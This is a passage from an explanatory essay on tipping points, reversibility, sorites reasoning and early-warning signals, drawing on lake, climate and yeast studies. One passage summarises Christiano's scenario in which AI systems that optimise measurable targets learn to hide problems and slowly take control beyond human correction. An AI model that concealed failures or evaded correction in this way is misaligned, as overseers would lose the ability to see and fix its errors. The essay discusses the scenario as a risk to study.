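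Observations give less support to the idea that lakes have two stable states. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, collected data on 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States and compared nutrient levels with chlorophyll, the green pigment that shows how much algae a lake contains. If the idea is right, lakes with similar nutrient levels should fall into two groups, one clear and one green. Single-year measurements are too noisy to show this, so they also used averages over up to five years.

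They first tried the method on simulated lakes. In lakes with two stable states, averaging over more years made the two groups more distinct but didn't help nutrients predict algae any better. When the simulated lakes had only one state, averaging brought the data closer to a single line. The real lakes behaved like the simulated lakes with one state. Among the 99 lakes with five years of data, nutrients explained 71% of the variation in chlorophyll in single years and 84% in the five-year averages, with no sign of two groups.

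This is a serious problem for anyone who uses lakes to show that gradual pressure normally leads to a sudden jump, but it doesn't prove that no lake jumps. The method could miss rare or short-lived shifts, because simulated lakes that only occasionally entered an unstable second state looked much the same as lakes that never did. Schindler (2012), in *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes*, also complained that lake managers had failed to allow for hysteresis during recovery. He considered long-term whole-lake experiments and case histories of lakes that recovered the only reliable evidence for policy.

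The doubts extend beyond lakes. Davidson and colleagues cite a large meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many earlier studies) that rarely found thresholds in how ecosystems respond to human pressure and mostly found gradual change. They also cite a review of 135 reported sudden shifts in fresh waters, very few of which met strict criteria for a true shift.

Ecologists draw different conclusions from results like these. Some argue that pooled data can hide real thresholds. In Martin's model, lakes with loss rates between 0.4 and 0.8 have tipping points at inflows between 0.23 and 0.51. A plot of the average state of a few hundred such lakes against their inflow would show a gradual rise, even though each lake jumps at its own tipping point. Measurement errors would make the jumps even harder to detect. On this view, a manager who knows that a threshold is possible should stay well away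 from it, even without knowing where it is.

Sceptics can accept all of this and still object to basing policy on thresholds. If noise and differences between cases hide a threshold even in good data, a manager can't use it to decide how much pressure to allow. People can also treat a published limit as permission to go right up to it. Focusing on sudden jumps can lead people to overlook steady damage that is just as bad. The list of known thresholds may also be misleading, because researchers who find a sudden shift are more likely to have a publishable result than those who find none.

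The sceptics have the better argument about whether to assume a threshold by default. Thresholds do occur, but the lake data suggest that even a well-understood reinforcing feedback is a poor reason to expect one in an unmeasured case. The advice to stay away from possible thresholds still holds, because it depends on how bad the jump would be as well as how likely it is.

### Large systems that change in parts

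A large system may also have several thresholds. *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) discusses this possibility for the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm surface water north and return cold water at depth. In a simple model with one northern region, the circulation is either on or off. Lohmann divides the north into eastern and western regions and exposes one to more warming and more fresh water than the other. The flow to one region then stops while the flow to the other continues. If one region gets more warming but less fresh water than the other, the model has two different partly collapsed states.

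The Greenland ice sheet has a similar mixture of conditions. The south is closer to melting, but it receives far more snow. In simulations, the ice sheet has four alternative stable states, including some in which only the northern or only the southern ice remains. Lohmann expects any loss of the Antarctic ice sheet to come in steps as well, since its glaciers sit in very different surroundings. The Amazon rainforest might respond to drought by breaking up into patches of forest and savannah rather than collapsing all at once.

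A long series of partial transitions looks like a gradual decline when only the total is measured, and may even look like a straight line if the parts tip at evenly spaced values of the driver. But each part can have its own hysteresis, in which case the decline is not reversible in the way that the lake with b = 3 is. If a hundred lakes with slightly different loss rates turn murky one after another, their average clarity falls smoothly, and it stays low when the farmers return to last year's inflow. A smooth curve for the whole is therefore no evidence that the decline is easy to reverse. Testing that requires reversing the pressure on at least some of the parts and seeing whether they recover.

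A society that delegates its work to AI also consists of many parts. Insurers might lose the ability to assess claims without AI several years before hospitals lose the ability to read scans without it, and some countries might keep skills that others give up. The parts that still have a skill can help those that have lost it, as Ford's suppliers helped Ford. As more parts lose the skill, less help is available, so society as a whole could have a threshold even where the individual losses are gradual.

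### Which gradual losses have a sharp threshold

Steady retirements can take the insurer past a point of no return without creating a threshold, and the staffing figures won't bend suddenly.

A threshold arises only if the loss speeds itself up. Suppose that as the department shrinks, the remaining assessors see less of a future in the work and resign sooner. If higher pay attracts enough newcomers at every size of the department, the department behaves like the lake with b = 3. It shrinks further than it would have without the earlier resignations, but it grows again when the managers change course. If resignations outpace hiring over some range of sizes, the department empties by itself once it falls below a certain size, and the managers then have to offer much more to refill it than they would have needed to offer to keep it staffed.

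Even in that case, a single critical number describes the danger only if the pressure changes slowly and nothing else disturbs the department. A competitor that hires away six assessors in one month can push the department past the point of no return while the usual figures still look safe. If the AI system changes faster than the assessors can learn to check its work, the critical limit is a rate of change, and it depends on how far behind they already are. Lohmann raises the same concern about the climate, because greenhouse gas levels are rising quickly compared with the time the deep ocean needs to adjust. With AI, the mismatch arises because training an experienced assessor takes years, while replacing a software system can take weeks. The department might lose the ability to check a system introduced over two years, even if it could have coped with the same system introduced in stages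 over twenty.

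## The argument that no single step removes the ability to reverse

When one of the insurer's forty assessors retires, it seems unlikely that this retirement alone decides whether the company can ever go back. The same seems true of each retirement after it. If no single retirement makes the difference, perhaps the company never loses the ability to go back. Or perhaps it does, but not at any particular moment, which would seem to leave a monitor with nothing to detect.

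Philosophers call this pattern of reasoning a sorites argument, after *soros*, the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces it to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain doesn't, two don't, and if two don't, three don't. Anyone who keeps going will conclude that a million grains don't make a heap either.

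The insurer's version has two premises and a conclusion:

- The company can go back before anyone has left.
- If it can go back after some number of departures, it can still go back after one more.
- Therefore it can go back after any number of departures.

R(n) means "the company can go back after n departures". The premises are R(0) and the small-step premise that, for every n, if R(n), then R(n + 1). By simple logic, R(0) gives R(1), R(1) gives R(2), and so on up to R(40). But a company with no assessors left and nobody to hire from can't go back, so something must be wrong with the premises.

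The argument also runs backwards. The company can't go back when it has no assessors. If it can't go back with none, adding one won't change that, and neither will adding a second. By the same reasoning, it can't go back with forty, before any have left. This version needs no new premise, because "if the company can go back now, it can go back after one more departure" is logically equivalent to "if it can't go back after one more departure, it can't go back now". The small-step premise therefore leads to "always reversible" if we start with forty assessors and "never reversible" if we start with none. The company clearly can go back with forty and can't with none, so the premise must be false.

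If R(0) is true and R(40) is false, then in standard logic there must be a smallest number of departures after which the company can't go back, and the last of those departures made the difference. It is therefore a contradiction to accept that the company can go back at the start and can't at the end, but deny that there is a point at which this changes. Anyone who wants this weaker conclusion has to explain why standard logic doesn't apply here, or why "some departure made the difference" means less than it seems to.

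There may be something to detect even if there is no exact point. *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* (Wright, 1994) compares a vague concept to a blurred shadow. If the shadow is tens of metres wide and a line across it is marked every centimetre, no mark seems to be in the light while the next is in the shade. A person walking along the line still passes from light into shade, and can tell when she is somewhere in the blur.

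### Why the small-step premise is tempting

The argument is appealing partly because of how people use vague words. Most people don't think one hair can make the difference between bald and not bald, and "able to go back" seems just as insensitive to one retirement. Philosophers call this insensitivity to small changes "tolerance".

The argument has an additional appeal when it is about reversal rather than heaps. If the managers can undo the latest change, they can get back to the previous state, and if they could return to the start from there, they can also return from the current state. This reasoning would hold if undoing a change cost nothing and took no time. But suppose that each change costs $2 million to undo and the company has $50 million to spend. It can reverse 25 changes but not 26, although the twenty-sixth costs no more to undo than the first. The company therefore has a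 precise point of no return, even though it can afford to undo any single change.

The small-step premise also has consequences that nobody would accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* describes how the logician George Boolos made this point using childhood. If a child is always still a child one day later, then anyone who is a child at one day old is also a child at 36,500 days old. For the insurer, the premise implies that if a company with forty assessors can go back, so can a company with none.

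### A sharp boundary that nobody can find

Epistemicists think that vague words have exact boundaries and that vagueness is a kind of ignorance. *Vagueness* (Williamson, 1994) defends the view that removing one particular grain turns a heap into something that isn't a heap, but that we cannot know which grain it is. On this view, the small-step premise is false, because one retirement ends the company's ability to go back, even though we cannot know which one.

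Wright sets out one of Williamson's main arguments for such boundaries, roughly as follows. Suppose that the company is a borderline case, so that neither "it can go back" nor "it can't go back" is true. Calling a sentence true adds nothing to what it says. So if "it can go back" isn't true, the company can't go back, and if "it can't go back" isn't true, then it is not the case that it can't. That is a contradiction, so one of the two sentences must be true after all. Wright's best reply is that the argument starts from the wrong idea of a borderline case. On his view, nothing has settled a borderline case, so one competent judge may say yes and another no without either being mistaken. If so, a borderline case doesn't rule out either answer, and the contradiction never arises.

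Williamson also has to explain why nobody can find the boundary, and his explanation, which relies on a margin for error, matters more for detection. Someone can know that a description applies to one case only if it also applies to slightly different cases. Otherwise she could easily have been wrong and was right only by luck.

The insurer, for example, needs at least fourteen experienced assessors to restore the department within five years. Suppose that a monitor's estimate of how many it has can be off by up to two. If there are fifteen and she believes that the company can go back, she is right, but she could easily have got the same estimate with only thirteen. The company must have at least sixteen assessors for her to know that it can go back, and eleven or fewer for her to know that it can't. With twelve to fifteen, she can't know either way. She will therefore never know, on the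 day it happens, that the decisive assessor has just left. But she can notice earlier that she no longer knows the company can go back.

If she also has to know that she knows, perhaps because she must certify the result, she needs a second margin. With the same error of two, she then needs eighteen assessors. Williamson denies that people who know something always know that they know it, although *Williamson on vagueness, the margin of error principle, and the KK principle* (2023) raises difficulties for his approach.

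So far this is ordinary measurement error, and a better count would narrow the gap. Williamson makes the bolder claim that even someone who can count every grain can't know the boundaries of words such as "heap". Dorr (2005), in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, points out that the ordinary principle can't explain this. If a hundred grains can make a heap, that is a necessary truth, so there is no similar situation in which someone who believed it would be wrong. Williamson has to appeal instead to situations in which people use the word "heap" slightly differently, so that the same judgement would have been false.

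The principle may also fail for some ordinary quantities. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that Williamson's reasoning does not work when the quantity has the same value in all similar situations. A lake's critical inflow may be like this, since it depends on the lake's own chemistry and could not easily have been different. If so, a researcher who doesn't know the critical inflow just lacks good data, and the margin-for-error principle gives no reason to think she could never find it.

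Most philosophers find it hard to believe that anything could fix an exact boundary for a word like "heap". Williamson answers that the way people use the word fixes it, through a relationship too complicated for anyone to know. Critics say this only adds more mysteries. Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, argues that borderline cases don't feel like ignorance. People hesitate to say whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full", just as they hesitate to say whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy, but somebody who knew all the relevant facts would still hesitate about the glass. Similarly, if a monitor has complete and accurate records of the insurer's staff, budget and training times and still can't say whether the insurer is "able to go back", another audit won't help her, whether Williamson or Dorr is right.

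Epistemicism does explain why the argument is so persuasive. On this view, exactly one of the forty links from R(0) to R(40) is false. Someone who has no idea which one it is should give each link a probability of 39 in 40, or 97.5%, of being true. She can reasonably rely on any one link, but she is certain to be wrong if she relies on all forty. *Probability and Danger* (Williamson, 2009) examines more generally what people can know when many small risks add up to a large one.

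### Some step, but no particular step

In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Fine (1975) keeps standard logic without assuming that vague words have hidden boundaries. Under his theory, supervaluationism, a sentence is true if it comes out true on every reasonable way of making its vague words precise, false if it comes out false on every one, and otherwise neither.

The insurer needs at least fourteen, ten or five assessors to go back, depending on its deadline and budget. Suppose these three minimums are the only reasonable ways to make "able to go back" precise. Then "the company can go back" is true with fourteen or more assessors, false with four or fewer, and neither true nor false with five to thirteen.

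On each of the three definitions, some departure removes the ability to go back. On the first it is the departure that leaves thirteen assessors, on the second the one that leaves nine, and on the third the one that leaves four. It is therefore true that some departure removes the ability, and the small-step premise is false. But no particular departure removes it on all three definitions, so nobody can point to a false link in the chain.

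A monitor who accepts this account would report a period instead of a date. If one assessor leaves every three months, the company loses the ability to go back after six years and nine months by the strictest definition, and after nine years by the most generous one. Both figures are useful to the managers, and neither depends on a hidden fact about the word "able".

Supervaluationists say that some departure removes the ability to reverse, but that no particular departure can be said to be the one that does. Many people feel cheated by this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their complaint as a worry about the theory's "ontological honesty". A supervaluationist would likewise say that somebody's childhood had a last day but deny that it had a sharp threshold. Fine replies that "either Herbert is bald or he isn't" works the same way, since it is true on every way of making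 "bald" precise even if nothing settles which half is right.

The ends of the period cause more trouble in practice. They are exact only because the example has exactly three definitions. What counts as a reasonable deadline is also vague, and might include twelve years or fifteen, so the unclear period has unclear ends. Fine discussed this problem of higher-order vagueness in 1975 and has since proposed a different approach, in which vagueness belongs to a whole range of cases and not to any single case. On this approach, somebody who goes through the forty staffing levels in order must withhold judgement somewhere, but not at any particular level.

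### Reversible to a degree

Degree theorists hold that truth comes in degrees, from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). "The company can go back" might be completely true when the company has fourteen assessors, become 0.1 less true with each departure, and be completely false when it has four.

In the standard version, an "if … then" sentence falls short of full truth only by as much as its second part is less true than its first. Each link in the insurer's chain is then at least 0.9 true. People accept the small-step premise because every instance of it is true or nearly true, but ten small losses in a row lower the truth value from 1 at the start to 0 at the conclusion. With a thousand smaller steps, each link could be 0.999 true and the conclusion would still end up at 0.

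Degrees of truth are an appealing way to describe a gradual loss, but they give the wrong result for some combined sentences. Williamson (2016) shows this with two heaps that match grain by grain. The same problem arises with two insurers that have the same staff, records and budget, each with nine assessors left. "The first can go back" is half true, and so is "the second can't". The usual rule gives an "and" sentence the value of its less true part, so "the first can go back and the second can't" is also half true. But the companies are identical, so the sentence should be completely false.

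Fine had raised the same kind of problem with a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "It is pink and it is red" is false, because the two colours exclude each other. If the blob is also a borderline case of "small", "it is pink and it is small" is unsettled. A rule that uses only the truth-values of the parts gives both sentences the same truth-value. Some degree theorists, such as Dorothy Edgington, avoid the problem by giving up such rules, so the objection doesn't defeat every degree theory.

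The numbers are also hard to justify. Nothing about a company with nine assessors makes it 0.5 able to go back rather than 0.4. A degree of truth is different from a probability. When Aengenheyster and colleagues give a 47% chance of staying below 2 K if a slow transition begins in 2040, they are expressing uncertainty about the outcome. A company could be half able to go back even if its future were certain.

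A monitor can keep the useful part of this idea without measuring truth. She can report that the cheapest way to reverse the change would have cost $10 million last year and would cost $20 million now. Managers can then see how fast they are losing the ability to reverse it, and she doesn't have to decide whether $20 million is still "feasible". Martin's cost of restoration applies the same approach to a lake.

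### A threshold in the system or a vague word

The claim that no single step removes the ability to reverse can be wrong because the system has a sharp threshold, or because the system declines smoothly while people use a vague word to describe it. The sorites argument does not distinguish between these two cases.

If there is a sharp threshold, the small-step premise is factually false, and no theory of vagueness is needed to show it. Fine's example is a camel loaded with straws, where there is nothing vague about whether its back is broken. When the back holds under some number of straws, it is tempting to conclude that one more won't break it only because any particular breaking point seems arbitrary.

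In Martin's lake with a loss rate of 0.8, one small increase in inflow makes the settled phosphorus level jump from 0.68 to 1.88. "Clear" is vague, and ecologists might reasonably draw the line at 0.8, 1 or 1.5, but the choice makes no difference here because the lake crosses all three lines in the same jump. In the lake with a loss rate of 3, the settled level rises smoothly through all these values, so the inflow at which the lake stops being clear depends on where they draw the line.

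One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether someone could reasonably worry that the line was crossed yesterday. According to the philosopher Hartry Field, it would be irrational for a man to fear that he became old a moment ago. If he knows his age and state of health, he has nothing further to fear. A lake manager, however, can reasonably fear that yesterday's inflow tipped the lake, because the lake's future depends on whether it did.

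It is a mistake to assume too soon that a question has no answer. An anatomist, for example, can find where a snake's tail begins by following the ribs. The philosopher Israel Scheffler warned that people who attribute a question to vague language tend to stop investigating it. So a monitor who hears that reliance on AI has no point of no return should ask whether anybody has looked for the mechanism that would produce one, which takes a model and data. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* makes the similar point that warnings always depend on some predictive model of outcomes.

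When the decline is smooth, much of the vagueness is in the word "feasible", and people can remove a lot of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes cases that are borderline only for a given method from absolute borderline cases, which no method could settle. For example, a mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index and, if she is still unsure, try a weight-for-height chart.

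Most doubts about the insurer are of the first kind. Two auditors who disagree about whether it can go back may have counted the staff differently, or one may be thinking of five years and the other of ten. Once they agree on a deadline and a cost limit, they can work out how many assessors the company needs. Some vagueness will remain, just as "tall for an eighteenth-century French man" still has borderline cases. The auditors may not know whether to count a half-trained assessor, or one who can handle burst pipes but not fraud. The company could set a test, such as agreeing with a panel of experts on 45 out of 50 old claims. If the auditors agree on all of this and still give different answers about one trainee, Wright would say that neither has to be wrong.

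Such a definition is a decision about how to use a word, but it need not be arbitrary. Raising an alarm at thirteen assessors and not at fourteen follows from the five-year deadline, and the managers can give reasons for the deadline, such as how long their customers would wait. Definitions like this matter most when something depends on the answer. In Williamson's example, a council charges someone with dumping a heap of sand in a public place. Whether that person has to pay a large fine may depend on what "heap" means, so it is better to define the word before the trial.

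There is also a psychological reason for deciding early. The philosopher Diana Raffman and two psychologists found that people classify the cases in a gradual series differently depending on the order in which they see them. Someone who moves through shades from blue towards green will at some point switch to saying "green", and if she then goes back, she keeps saying "green" for some shades she had called blue. If people judge reversibility in the same way, an auditor who has followed the company since it had forty assessors may call it recoverable when a newcomer who has just seen a failed competitor would not. Writing the criterion down early gives both of them the same threshold to apply.

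### Whether anyone agrees that it has happened

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019), an AI alignment researcher, describes a world that slowly comes under the control of systems pursuing goals that are easy to measure. Companies want profit, police forces want fewer reported crimes, and machine learning makes such targets much easier to hit. At first, people notice when a target no longer matches what they wanted, and they correct it. Later, the systems become too complicated for people to notice and correct these problems. Christiano warns that the world might go wrong without "any discrete point where consensus recognizes" that this has happened.

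This is a claim about recognition rather than another version of the sorites argument, because Christiano's reasons have little to do with small steps or vague words. He expects that people really will be getting richer for a while and that informed observers will disagree about whether the state of the world is good or bad. He also expects some of the systems to be good at hiding problems, because looking prosperous is one of the things they are optimising for. All of this could happen even in a society with a threshold as sharp as the lake's.

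In the second half of the essay, Christiano does claim that a point of no return exists. He describes a world that depends so heavily on automated systems that a single shock, such as a war or a cyberattack, could make many of them fail together. Eventually, he writes, "we reach the point where we could not recover" from such a failure. He gives no date and does not say whether the point is sharp. He thinks people may not respond until they have had a clear warning, and that if they are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one. So there could be a point of no return without any public event to mark it.

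A dramatic event might not produce agreement either. *Warning shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a warning that would once have united a country can now be reframed or dismissed before people take it in. But people often agree that a change has happened even when it has no sharp boundary, as when they can see that a man has gone bald but can't name the day it happened.

Christiano's remark therefore does not imply that there is nothing to detect. An ecologist with the right instruments may be able to tell that a lake is close to tipping even while the people who live around it disagree about whether anything is wrong. Consensus affects whether people act on a warning, but a few people can detect a danger without it.

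## Critical slowing down as a warning before a tipping point

An ecologist can check whether a lake is close to tipping by timing how quickly it recovers from a storm. If the water takes longer to clear than it did after a similar storm ten years ago, the clear state has probably become less stable, even if the lake looks just as clear on a calm day. A system's recovery rate is the speed at which it returns to its stable state after a small disturbance. As certain kinds of tipping point approach, this rate falls towards zero, a process called critical slowing down. An early-warning signal is a measurable trend that people take as a sign of critical slowing down.

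### Why recovery slows down

Suppose that a lake has settled at some phosphorus level and a storm adds a small amount x. As long as x is small, the lake gets rid of it at a speed proportional to x:

dx/dt = −kx.

After time t, a fraction e^(−kt) of the disturbance remains, where k is the recovery rate. Half of the disturbance is gone after about 0.7 units of time if k = 1, and after about 7 units if k = 0.1.

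In Martin's lake, a little extra phosphorus increases both the losses and the release from the mud. The recovery rate is the difference between the two effects:

k = b − 8P^7/(1 + P^8)^2.

Setting this same expression to zero gave the lake's critical inflows, so the recovery rate must reach zero exactly where the clear state disappears.

Recovery also slows in systems other than lakes. At a bifurcation, where a stable state turns unstable or merges with an unstable one, a small disturbance neither shrinks nor grows, so just before that point it must shrink very slowly. Van Nes and Scheffer (2007), in *Slow Recovery from Perturbations as a Generic Indicator*, credit the ecologist Christian Wissel with proving in 1984 that this holds for all continuous differential equations. They add that recovery also slows before milder changes, such as when a steady population is about to start cycling.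 Slowing down is therefore a sign that a stable state is weakening, but it doesn't show what will replace that state.

### Reading the recovery rate from fluctuations

Weather, volcanoes and other disturbances push the Earth's climate all the time, so the record of its fluctuations contains information about how quickly it recovers, even though nobody can push the climate deliberately and time its recovery.

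Suppose that small random shocks of typical size s keep hitting the system. In each short interval they add s² to the variance of x per unit of time, while recovery removes 2k times the variance. The two balance when

variance = s²/(2k).

Autocorrelation measures how closely a value resembles the value a time t earlier. Over that time the system keeps a share e^(−kt) of its old deviation, and the new shocks have nothing to do with the old ones, so

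autocorrelation = e^(−kt).

Many works use both formulas, including *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025), which uses a negative rate in place of k.

If the recovery rate falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance rises tenfold, from 0.5s² to 5s², and the autocorrelation at an interval of one unit rises from 0.37 to 0.90. New shocks arrive before the system has recovered from earlier ones, so their effects accumulate and each value becomes a good predictor of the next.

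The variance also depends on s, so a stormier decade raises it even if the lake is as stable as before. Autocorrelation doesn't depend on s, but *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) points out that both can rise without a tipping point if successive shocks become more alike.

According to *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026), the formulas also require the system to recover much more slowly than the shocks come and go, but much faster than the driver changes. The condition on the driver gets harder to meet as the tipping point approaches, because the recovery time, 1/k, grows without limit.

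### How late the signal comes in the lake

The formulas give the following values for the lake with b = 0.8. The variance is relative to its value at very low inflow, and the clear state disappears at an inflow of just under 0.51.

| Inflow | Phosphorus in the water | Recovery rate | Relative variance | Autocorrelation after one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
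| 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 0.48 |
| 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.3 | 0.53 |
| 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 2.6 | 0.73 |
| 0.505 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 3.6 | 0.80 |
| 0.509 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 10 | 0.92 |

At an inflow of 0.40, the farms have gone almost 80% of the way to the tipping point, but the recovery rate has fallen by only 8%. In one illustration, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen treat a signal as detectable once it is 50% above its starting level. The variance in this lake reaches that threshold at an inflow of 0.474. If the farms start at 0.10 and add 0.01 at a time, the variance passes the threshold on the 38th step and the lake tips on the 41st.

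An ecologist would also have to estimate the variance from a limited record. For fluctuations of this kind, the typical relative error of the estimate is about √(2/(kT)), where T is the length of the record. With a record of 50 units, which was Martin's time horizon, the error is 23% at an inflow of 0.40, too large to detect a 9% rise in variance. At 0.50 the error is 36%, but the variance has more than doubled, so the rise would be detectable. However, the farms would have to hold the inflow at 0.50 for all 50 units.

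The signal comes so late because this lake's mud releases phosphorus abruptly. In a lake with a gentler release (q = 2 instead of 8, and b = 0.6), the recovery rate has already dropped by a third when the inflow is halfway to its tipping point. In the abrupt lake, the drop at halfway is less than 1%. Van Nes and Scheffer studied six ecological models and found that slowing down became apparent "quite far from a threshold point" in all of them. Their result is compatible with the table, but anyone watching a real system would need to know the shape of its feedback to tell how early to expect a signal.

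Very close to the tipping point, the details of the system matter less. As Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen explain, the recovery rate there falls as the square root of the remaining distance, so it halves when the distance shrinks to a quarter. The square of the recovery rate therefore falls in a straight line, and extending that line to zero should give the tipping point. In the lake, measurements at inflows of 0.50 and 0.505 give an estimate of 0.51, which is correct. Measurements at 0.40 and 0.45 give 0.59, and farmers who trusted that figure would tip the lake long before they reached it.

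### The standard procedure

Researchers usually have a single record of measurements and don't know the equation behind it. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) explain how to analyze such a record in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*. They demonstrate the procedure on a simulated population that collapses when grazing becomes too heavy. The grazing rate rises steadily over 1,000 time steps, and the population collapses at about step 970.

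Researchers first cut the record off before the collapse, since points from the collapse itself would inflate the indicators. The measurements also have to be evenly spaced, and frequent enough to record the system while it is still recovering from a disturbance.

The researchers then remove the slow trend by drawing a smooth curve through the data and keeping only the deviations from it. They do this because the population shrinks as grazing increases, and a series that drifts downwards looks autocorrelated even if it recovers from every disturbance immediately. A curve that follows the data too closely also removes the slow fluctuations that the method is meant to detect.

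The next step is to calculate the autocorrelation and standard deviation in a moving window. In the example, the window covers 485 points, half of the record. It starts at the beginning of the record and moves forward one point at a time, which produces a new series for each indicator.

Kendall's tau measures whether that series is rising. Across all possible pairs of dates, it is the share in which the later value is higher minus the share in which it is lower. A series that always rises scores 1, one that always falls scores −1, and one with no trend scores about 0. Autocorrelation in the simulated population scored 0.944, so the later value was higher in about 97% of pairs.

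A high tau can arise by chance. Two neighbouring windows share 484 of their 485 points, so an indicator changes smoothly and can drift upwards for a long time at random. The usual significance test for tau assumes independent values and would therefore give far too many false alarms. Instead, researchers generate surrogate data, typically 1,000 artificial series that resemble the real one in properties such as variance and overall autocorrelation but have no built-in trend towards a tipping point. They then calculate tau for each series in the same way. If only 10 of the 1,000 have a tau as high as that of the real series, the probability of getting such a trend by chance is about 1%.

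Finally, they repeat the analysis with other window lengths and smoother or rougher curves. A trend that appears with only one combination is weak evidence.

### Timing the recovery in the laboratory

The most direct test is to disturb a living population and measure how fast it recovers as it is pushed closer to collapse. Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012) did this in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, using cyanobacteria, microbes that need light but are harmed by too much of it. In a dense culture they shade one another. If strong light kills some, the rest get less shade and more die, which is a reinforcing feedback.

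The researchers kept two cultures and turned up the light a little every day. Every four or five days they flushed each culture with fresh medium, which removed 3–5% of the cells, and timed the regrowth. Both cultures stayed fairly dense until they collapsed, so counting cells would have given little warning. But regrowth slowed progressively in both over six such disturbances (P = 0.001 for the two together). The result held, less strongly, when they excluded the last disturbance before the collapse (P = 0.015). Photosynthetic efficiency, measured separately, also declined steadily and was close to zero at the end.

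The indirect signals did less well. Autocorrelation in the small daily fluctuations rose (P = 0.007), but the variance showed no clear trend. The experiment was not designed around random shocks, and some of the fluctuations came from the lamps and the measuring equipment. Veraart and colleagues do not think slowing down can predict the date of a collapse, because a chance shock will always tip the system before it reaches the bifurcation. They suggest using recovery rates to rank similar systems from resilient to fragile.

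Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, also measured where the tipping point was. They grew yeast in sucrose, which the cells break down outside their bodies. Each cell benefits from the sugar its neighbours release, so sparse populations grow more slowly. Every day the team moved a small fraction of each population into fresh medium. The driver was the dilution factor. At a factor of 750, for example, they moved one cell in 750.

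The team started populations at many densities under eight dilution factors to map the stable density and the critical density below which a population died out. At a factor of 250, every population survived. Between 500 and 1,600, a population survived only if it started above the critical density, and the two densities moved closer together as the factor rose. At still higher factors the two densities met, and every population died. The team also gave some populations a one-day salt shock. Populations at low dilution factors recovered, but those at higher factors died out, even though they had been stable before the shock.

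The fluctuations behaved as the theory predicts. Their standard deviation more than doubled as the tipping point approached, and it rose more than fourfold relative to the shrinking average density. Both measures began to climb at a dilution factor of around 1,000, well before the collapse. The time over which fluctuations stayed correlated grew from less than two days to more than a week, mostly at factors above 1,200. Skewness, a measure of how lopsided the fluctuations are, had also been proposed as a signal but showed no systematic change.

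This is the clearest evidence that the mechanism works in living things. However, Dai and colleagues held each dilution factor constant and watched at least 46 identical populations for five days. Having that many populations let them estimate a variance in such a short time. Someone monitoring a unique lake has to estimate it from one long record, during which the pressure on the lake keeps rising.

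### A whole lake and its neighbour

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tested the method on an entire lake. Peter Lake in Michigan was full of small fish that eat tiny water animals. The researchers wanted to make largemouth bass, which eat the small fish, dominant there, and to see whether the shift would give warning signs in the algae, two steps below the small fish in the food chain. They left neighboring Paul Lake, where bass already dominated, undisturbed for comparison. If a hot summer or heavy rain disturbed the algae, the effect would show up in both lakes.

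Peter Lake had about 39 adult bass at the start. The team added 12 in July 2008 and 30 more in June and July 2009. The bass then bred, and by the end of August 2009 the lake held about 1,300 young bass. The small fish moved into the shallows and formed shoals, and their numbers fell. By August 2010 the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of algae.

The team measured chlorophyll every day in the summers of 2008 to 2010 and calculated the indicators over the previous 28 days. Peter Lake's recovery rate dropped almost to zero in July 2009 and was near zero again in early summer 2010. Its variance was far above Paul Lake's for most of 2009 and early 2010. These signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete. The researchers also removed the patterns that simple linear processes can produce and tested whether any structure was left. They found some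 in Peter Lake (P = 0.011) but could not show any in Paul Lake (P = 0.184).

The neighbouring lake makes this much stronger evidence than a record from a single lake, since weather can't explain the difference. But it is one experiment on one pair of lakes, and "before the change was complete" is a lenient test, because the food web was already being reorganised when the signals appeared. With so many young bass on the way, removing the 42 added adults in July 2009 might no longer have stopped the change. Carpenter and colleagues say they did not test whether anyone could have reversed it after the warning. They also note that they had set up close to ideal conditions, with a slow driver, frequent measurements and a reference lake. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter concedes that such intense monitoring may not be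 practical for every threatened ecosystem.

### Eight ancient climate shifts

For the climate, critical slowing down can only be tested as a warning sign on past events. In *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008) examined eight abrupt shifts in the geological record. The oldest was the end of "greenhouse Earth" about 34 million years ago, when ice caps formed on a planet with a tropical climate. The most recent was the drying of North Africa about 5,000 years ago, which turned savannah with scattered lakes into desert. The others included the ends of four ice ages. The evidence came from sea-floor sediments and ice cores drilled in Greenland and Antarctica.

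The analysis used the standard procedure, with a window half the length of each record, and only data from before the shift. Autocorrelation rose in all eight cases, but the strength of the trend varied widely. Kendall's tau was 0.83 for the end of greenhouse Earth, 0.80 for the end of the last ice age, and 0.69 for the end of the Younger Dryas, a cold spell after which Greenland suddenly warmed by about ten degrees. In the weakest case it was 0.17, meaning that the later of two values was higher in fewer than 60% of pairs.

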